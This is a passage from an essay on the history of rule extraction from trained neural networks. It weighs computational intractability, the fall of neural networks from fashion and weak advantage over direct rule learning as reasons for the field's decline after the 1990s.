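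After merging, however, both versions of the network gave the same two rules. The length of the shortest complete list of rules from inputs to outputs depends on the function the network computes, not on how neatly the computation is divided among neurons. For example, a neuron that is on when at least 26 of 51 inputs are true is easy to understand, but describing it exactly takes about 2.5 × 10^14 conjunctive rules.

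An exact rule for a neuron also requires more detail than a label for its main function. A label such as "legal language" may describe what a neuron in a language model responds to, but an exact rule would have to specify which texts activate the neuron, how strongly they do so, and any effects outside its main function. If 10% of the neurons in a model with 100,000 have no main function, 10,000 neurons would lack even a short label.

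Rules can be hard to check even when a network's neurons are readable. In the networks built from satisfiability formulas, each hidden unit has exactly one role, yet checking a rule is co-NP-complete.

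## How researchers explained the decline, and what the record shows

No good yearly count of papers on rule extraction exists, so the decline is hard to date. El Mekkaoui and colleagues came closest in a 2023 review, where they sorted the 89 papers they covered by year. They found a first method in 1988, many papers during the 1990s, a decline after that, and renewed interest in recent years.

### When the work declined

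El Mekkaoui and colleagues' selection criteria probably make the decline look steeper than it was. They left out papers that only applied an existing method, dealt with fuzzy rules, or studied models other than feedforward networks. A researcher who moved to another kind of network in 2002, or who started using extraction to assess loan applications, would drop out of the count without having stopped work. The count can also understate the decline relative to the field, because machine learning was growing and even a steady number of papers would have been a shrinking share of it.

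*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025) provides a second, rougher series. This review covers extraction from other models as well as neural networks, and its numbered table lists the methods by date. Entries 53 to 62 are three methods from 2001, four from 2002, two from 2003 and one from 2004, an average of 2.5 a year. If the 52 earlier entries were spread evenly over 1988 to 2000, there would be four a year. That is a modest decline, and with numbers this small, one or two productive research groups could account for it.

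Individual publications also suggest a slow decline. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reported very high fidelity on standard examples and real applications. Their article ran to 53 pages in *Artificial Intelligence* and has 190 Scopus citations, so the subject still had an audience. Zhou called rule extraction a "hot topic" in 2004. A year later, in the journal review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson described that branch of the subject as active since the early 1990s. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, was still presenting new algorithms that, like Trepan, grow a decision tree from a network's answers.

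By then, some of the work on rule extraction had moved from neural networks to support vector machines, a rival kind of classifier. In *Quo Vadis?*, Diederich, Tickle and Geva (2010) looked back on two decades of extracting rules from neural networks. The latest study of such extraction in their bibliography dates from 2003, and the five later works on rule extraction all concern support vector machines. Diederich had taken up support vector machines himself, so the list reflects his interests as well as the field's.

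Work on feedforward networks therefore seems to have peaked in the 1990s and declined over the following decade. These dates don't suggest that researchers stopped abruptly after Golea presented the hardness proof in 1996.

### What researchers in the field blamed

In their 1999 paper, Craven and Shavlik blamed the disappointing impact of rule extraction on several issues that researchers commonly overlooked. They still thought that the ability to describe complex learned models was more important than ever, and that rule extraction could matter to data mining and neural network research.

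Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sheffield, repeats some of their advice:

- Make the method general enough to work on networks that other people have already trained, and preferably on models that aren't networks at all.
- Find collaborators who have a network they want to understand.
- Publish the software.
- Let the user trade fidelity against readability.
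- Return a rough description early and keep refining it for as long as the user lets the program run.

Most of this advice is about getting people to use the methods. Only the last item directly concerns computing time, and it is based on the assumption that time will be limited.

Jacobsson was more critical of his own branch of the field, which extracts rules from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Extraction usually produces a finite state machine, which is a limited set of states with rules for moving between them. The extraction program divides the network's possible states into regions, runs the network to see which region follows which, and merges regions that behave alike.

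Jacobsson wrote that if these methods had really succeeded, they would have been among the first tools people tried on a new recurrent network. He found almost no comparisons between methods, no common direction, and very slow progress, if any, towards more complex networks. Later researchers had widely reused only the first algorithm, which Giles and colleagues published in 1992. No one had tested the fidelity of the extracted rules separately from their accuracy.

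The amount of computation was a problem for recurrent networks too. The algorithm of Giles and colleagues divides the range of each state unit into q equal intervals, so n units give q^n regions. With three intervals, ten units give 59,049 regions and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The program explores only the regions the network reaches, which can be far fewer. Jacobsson and Ziemke wrote a report in 2003 on reducing the complexity of extraction, but in his 2006 thesis Jacobsson does not single out the amount of computation as the reason for the slow progress.

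Some critics objected on principle. In 1993, Kolen called extraction from recurrent networks "fool's gold" because the state of such a network varies continuously, and two ways of dividing its states into regions can make the same network look like two different kinds of machine. Casey partly answered this in 1996 by proving that extraction can work if the network robustly models a finite state machine. According to Zhou, Roy objected that traditional connectionist theory does not allow a separate procedure to read a network's weights, as rule extraction often does.

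Zhou complained that researchers confused two goals. They usually wanted rules to meet four criteria at once, taken from the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. (Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify new cases in the same way.) But rules can't be much more accurate than a network and also agree with it closely. If the network is right on 85% of cases and the rules on 90%, they must disagree on at least 5%, so fidelity can't exceed 95%.

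Zhou had met this problem with an algorithm that he and two colleagues published in 2003. It could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, and the scorecard didn't help them choose. He proposed ignoring fidelity when the goal is a readable and accurate model, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network.

In 2008, Diederich wrote that generating many rules with many antecedents was an inherent problem of rule extraction, especially for methods that learn from a network's answers. He said such large rule sets explain little or nothing. In a 2010 chapter, he, Tickle and Geva identified two different obstacles, a lack of evaluation techniques in experiments and a lack of larger benchmark data sets. They reported significant applications, but data-mining tools generally did not include rule extraction, and they thought a commercial breakthrough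 might still be some time away.

| Source | Main complaint or explanation | What it says about computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik, 1999 | Too little impact, and several overlooked issues | Advice to refine rules as time allows |
| Zhou, 2004 | Confusion between two goals | A passing mention of NP-hardness |
| Jacobsson, 2006 | Few comparisons and no common direction | Efficiency is one of four competing goals |
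| Diederich, 2008 | Rule sets too large to explain anything | Exponential search and Golea's proof |
| Diederich, Tickle and Geva, 2010 | Weak evaluation and small benchmarks | Not among the obstacles they single out |
| El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2023 | Possibly reduced interest in neural networks | The major problem of subset algorithms, but not given as the reason for the decline |

Several of these researchers knew about the computational demands of rule extraction, but none gave them as the main reason for the decline. This is only mild evidence that those demands were unimportant, because most of the researchers were also proposing a remedy and so had a reason to stress problems they could help solve. Craven and Shavlik described how their own work addressed the overlooked issues, Jacobsson had a new algorithm, and Diederich wanted to borrow measures from information retrieval. A researcher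 who gave up because a search never finished would also be unlikely to write a retrospective.

### Three explanations

The first possible explanation is that the problem was intractable. If this drove researchers away, we would expect them to have complained about how much computation extraction required and turned to approximate methods, and we would not expect exact extraction to have recovered later.

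Rule extraction may also have declined because neural networks went out of fashion. If so, the two should have declined together, and researchers should have started extracting rules from whatever models replaced networks, then returned to networks when they became popular again.

Finally, extraction may have offered too little advantage over simpler methods. People who wanted readable rules would then have learned them directly from data, without training a network first.

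These explanations can all be partly true, and some evidence fits more than one of them. For example, a researcher may prefer an approximate black-box method because it is fast or because it works on every kind of model.

### Evidence on computing cost

The predicted complaints appeared as early as 1993, when Towell and Shavlik criticised how much computation subset search required. A year later, Craven and Shavlik recast extraction as a learning problem. The shift towards approximation therefore began two years before Golea's proof, when researchers already knew that subset search was slow.

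The shift continued after 2000. Of the ten methods dated 2001 to 2004 in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, six treat the model as a black box and four look inside a network. Treating the network as a black box did not remove every concern about computing time, though. According to Diederich, Golea also showed that Craven and Shavlik's 1994 algorithm does not run in polynomial time in the worst case. In 2008, Dancey still discussed computing time when setting out limitations and future directions.

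Work on exact extraction continued after 1996, so the hardness proof did not end it. Zhou criticised several papers for concentrating on fidelity or for claiming that it was perfect or could be made as high as desired. Three of them appeared between 1998 and 2000. Chalup, Hayward and Diederich worked with networks trained on elementary number tasks. Bologna used a network whose units respond in steps. Maire traced flat-sided regions backwards through the network. The first two papers dealt with simple tasks or a special kind of unit, so their success is consistent with a worst-case proof about networks in general.

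Exact extraction from ordinary networks did not return on a large scale when deep learning revived interest in explaining networks. Most later exact methods needed specially designed networks or explained one decision at a time. This fits the intractability explanation better than the simplest version of the fashion explanation, which would predict that both exact and approximate methods would revive.

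Much of the new interest went to attribution methods, which score how much each input affects the output. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that these methods mainly explain single decisions, whereas 78 of the 81 rule-extraction methods in their review describe the whole network. They also reported that, unlike rules, most attribution methods do not show how the important inputs work together.

The causal index, an attribution method from the 1990s, shows how much computation this approach can save. For a given input and output, it multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the products. A program can do this layer by layer without searching through combinations of inputs, using about one multiplication per weight for each output.

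The causal index can miss how inputs interact. Suppose one hidden unit is on when x is true and y is false, and another is on when y is true and x is false. Each has a weight of 1 from one input and −1 from the other, and the output is on when either hidden unit is on. The output then depends on both inputs, and two short rules would describe the network exactly, but the causal index for each input is 1 − 1 = 0.

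The popularity of attribution doesn't prove that researchers moved away from computationally demanding methods because of the computation required, though it is consistent with that explanation. Many users only want to know why the network made one decision. For an image with thousands of pixels, they may also find a highlighted region more useful than a rule about individual pixels.

### When neural networks fell from favour

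Neural networks as a whole did lose popularity around the time rule extraction declined. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) wrote that networks had been very popular in the early 1990s but that researchers had turned away from them in the previous five years. They recalled that the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had remarked in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was associated with a lower chance of acceptance, and "support vector machines" with a higher one. Simard and colleagues had not given up on networks, and their paper gave practical advice on getting good results from them in document analysis, starting with making the training set as large as possible.

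A researcher who wanted to publish around 2000 therefore had a reason to avoid neural networks, unrelated to the difficulty of extracting rules. This supports the tentative explanation of El Mekkaoui and colleagues, but the timing alone is only suggestive. A better test would compare the number of extraction papers with that of all neural network papers each year. If the ratio stayed constant, the general decline of networks would be enough to explain the decline of extraction, but if it fell, something specific to extraction must have contributed.

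Fashion also doesn't explain why extraction had so little impact while networks were still popular. Craven and Shavlik's 1999 complaint covered nearly a decade of active research, and networks had been popular for much of that time.

The second prediction, that extraction would move to the models that replaced networks, holds up well. A support vector machine compares a new case with selected training examples, called support vectors. It predicts the positive class when

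Σ αᵢ·yᵢ·K(xᵢ, x) + b > 0,

where x is the new case, xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is its class (1 or −1), αᵢ is a positive weight learned in training, K measures similarity and b is a constant. Like a network, the trained model is a collection of numbers, so it has the same need for explanation. Diederich's 2008 chapter introduced a whole book on extracting rules from these machines, and he wrote that much of the motivation carried over from neural networks.

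The computational limits also apply to support vector machines. In the simplest one, K multiplies the two cases feature by feature and adds up the products. The whole formula then reduces to a single threshold unit, with one weight per feature plus a constant, so an exact list of conjunctive rules can be just as long as before. Moving to support vector machines did not avoid the length problem, which suggests that researchers moved because the machines were popular and often accurate.

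Researchers had designed support vector machines for data with many features, such as text, speech and images, but most extraction studies tested them on benchmarks with few features. Diederich therefore thought the results were "not very meaningful". Black-box extraction was trivial on these benchmarks, because a program could train a decision tree on the machine's outputs.

In his own experiment, he and several colleagues trained support vector machines on 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf to recognise the author, topic or emotional tone. They then trained See5, a decision-tree program, to reproduce the support vector machines' answers. See5 could not handle all the word features efficiently, so they gave it only the first 200.

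For one author, See5 produced seven rules with 17 antecedents in total, and their classifications differed from the machine's on only 2.3% of the cases used to build them. For one topic, it produced 11 rules with 29 antecedents, and the classifications differed on 5.0%. One of these rules assigned an article to "other topic" if 11 words, including "oil", "world" and "Jordan", were all absent or infrequent. Diederich considered this rule particularly problematic. Readers can check it but learn little from it about the article's topic.

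The rules for emotional tone had an error of 1.7% on the 120 cases used to build them, but 13.3% in tenfold cross-validation, where they missed nearly all the positive cases. Only eight of the 120 cases were positive, so always answering "other emotion" would have given an error of 6.7%. Rules can therefore have a low error on the cases used for extraction and still be useless, which supports the later complaint by Diederich, Tickle and Geva about weak evaluation.

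Researchers also extracted rules from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Craven applied Trepan to groups of networks in 1996, before networks fell from favour. Researchers later did the same with groups of decision trees, which are often more accurate than a single tree but much harder to read. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) refers to many studies that approximate such ensembles with single trees or rule sets. As with support vector machines, researchers still wanted readable rules when the popular models changed.

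The fashion explanation's last prediction, a return to networks, also came true. El Mekkaoui and colleagues linked the renewed interest in rule extraction to the return of interpretability as a research topic. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan reviewed work from January 2017 to June 2025 on explaining deep networks with symbols such as rules. By then, the field included extraction, methods that build symbolic knowledge into a network, and systems that combine networks and symbolic reasoning from the start.

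Fashion therefore explains fairly well how much work researchers did and which models they studied, but less well why they increasingly settled for approximations and for explanations of single decisions.

### Whether extraction was worth the trouble

Someone who only wants readable rules can train a program such as C4.5 directly on the data. Zhou argued that if another method is more accurate than a network on a problem, people should use that method. Extraction is therefore worth considering only when the network predicts better and the extracted rules keep enough of that advantage.

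Published comparisons suggest that rules extracted from neural networks are often more accurate than rules learned directly from data. Craven and Shavlik, in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, found that their extracted rules classified new cases better than C4.5's rules. Dancey tested his tree-growing algorithms on 16 real data sets and found that extracted trees could be more accurate than trees learned directly. Löfström and Johansson wrote that many studies had reported a similar advantage. So the strongest version of the weak-advantage explanation, that extraction gained nothing over direct learning, is wrong.

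However, the advantage was often small. Trepan's lead over C4.5 was no more than about three percentage points on five of Craven's six problems, even though Craven had chosen problems that suited networks. Many of the other favourable comparisons also came from people who were testing their own extraction methods and had the skill and motivation to make them work.

To gain those few points, a user had to choose a network design, train it, extract rules and check them. By 2000, researchers still had no reliable criteria for predicting which problems would justify this effort. A cautious user would therefore have trained a decision tree for comparison, and might well have stopped there if it was accurate enough.

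Evidence about what users chose is scarce. The best available clue is Diederich, Tickle and Geva's report that most data-mining tools lacked rule extraction in 2010. Decision-tree learners were standard in such tools. This fits the prediction that users preferred models learned directly from data, but users may also have passed over rule extraction because their software didn't offer it. In 1999, Craven and Shavlik were still urging researchers to publish their programs.

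The weak-advantage explanation also applies to only one of Zhou's two goals, because an engineer can't use a tree learned directly from the data to find out why a particular network fails.

It is unclear how many people in the 1990s needed to explain an existing network. In many of the experiments, researchers had trained the networks themselves on benchmark data, so they could always have learned a decision tree directly from the data. Craven and Shavlik advised researchers to find collaborators who had their own networks, which suggests that such collaborations were too rare. Jacobsson thought these collaborators would be easy to find, because people who apply new networks to new problems would benefit from knowing what the networks had learned.
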